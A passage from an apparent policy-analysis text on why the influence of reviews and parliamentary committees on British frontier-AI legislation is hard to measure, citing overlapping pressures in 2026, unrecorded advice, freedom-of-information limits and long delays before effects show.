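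Several pressures can also act on a government at once. In the autumn of 2026, British ministers faced AI attacks, American pressure over access to models, advice from their own institute and criticism from two committees, all within about three months. If ministers introduce a frontier bill in 2027, any of these could reasonably be credited with causing it. The committees would look more influential if the bill adopted one of their more unusual ideas, such as a power to pause high-risk training, than if it only required companies to report incidents.

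Some of the most important advice leaves no public record. A reviewer can drop a proposal after a phone call, and a company head can change a minister's mind over dinner. Freedom of information requests recover some of the missing information, as they did with Clifford's investments, but governments can often withhold advice to ministers. Interviews also help, although people tend to overestimate how persuasive they were.

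Other effects take years to appear. Tama looked for results within two years, which is practical for a researcher but would miss ideas that governments take up later. By that standard, it is too early to judge the reviews in the table that reported in 2025 or 2026. An audit of the 2026 reviews in perhaps 2033, like the one France's audit court made of Cédric Villani's 2018 report, could compare what reviewers asked for with the laws and budgets of several later governments.
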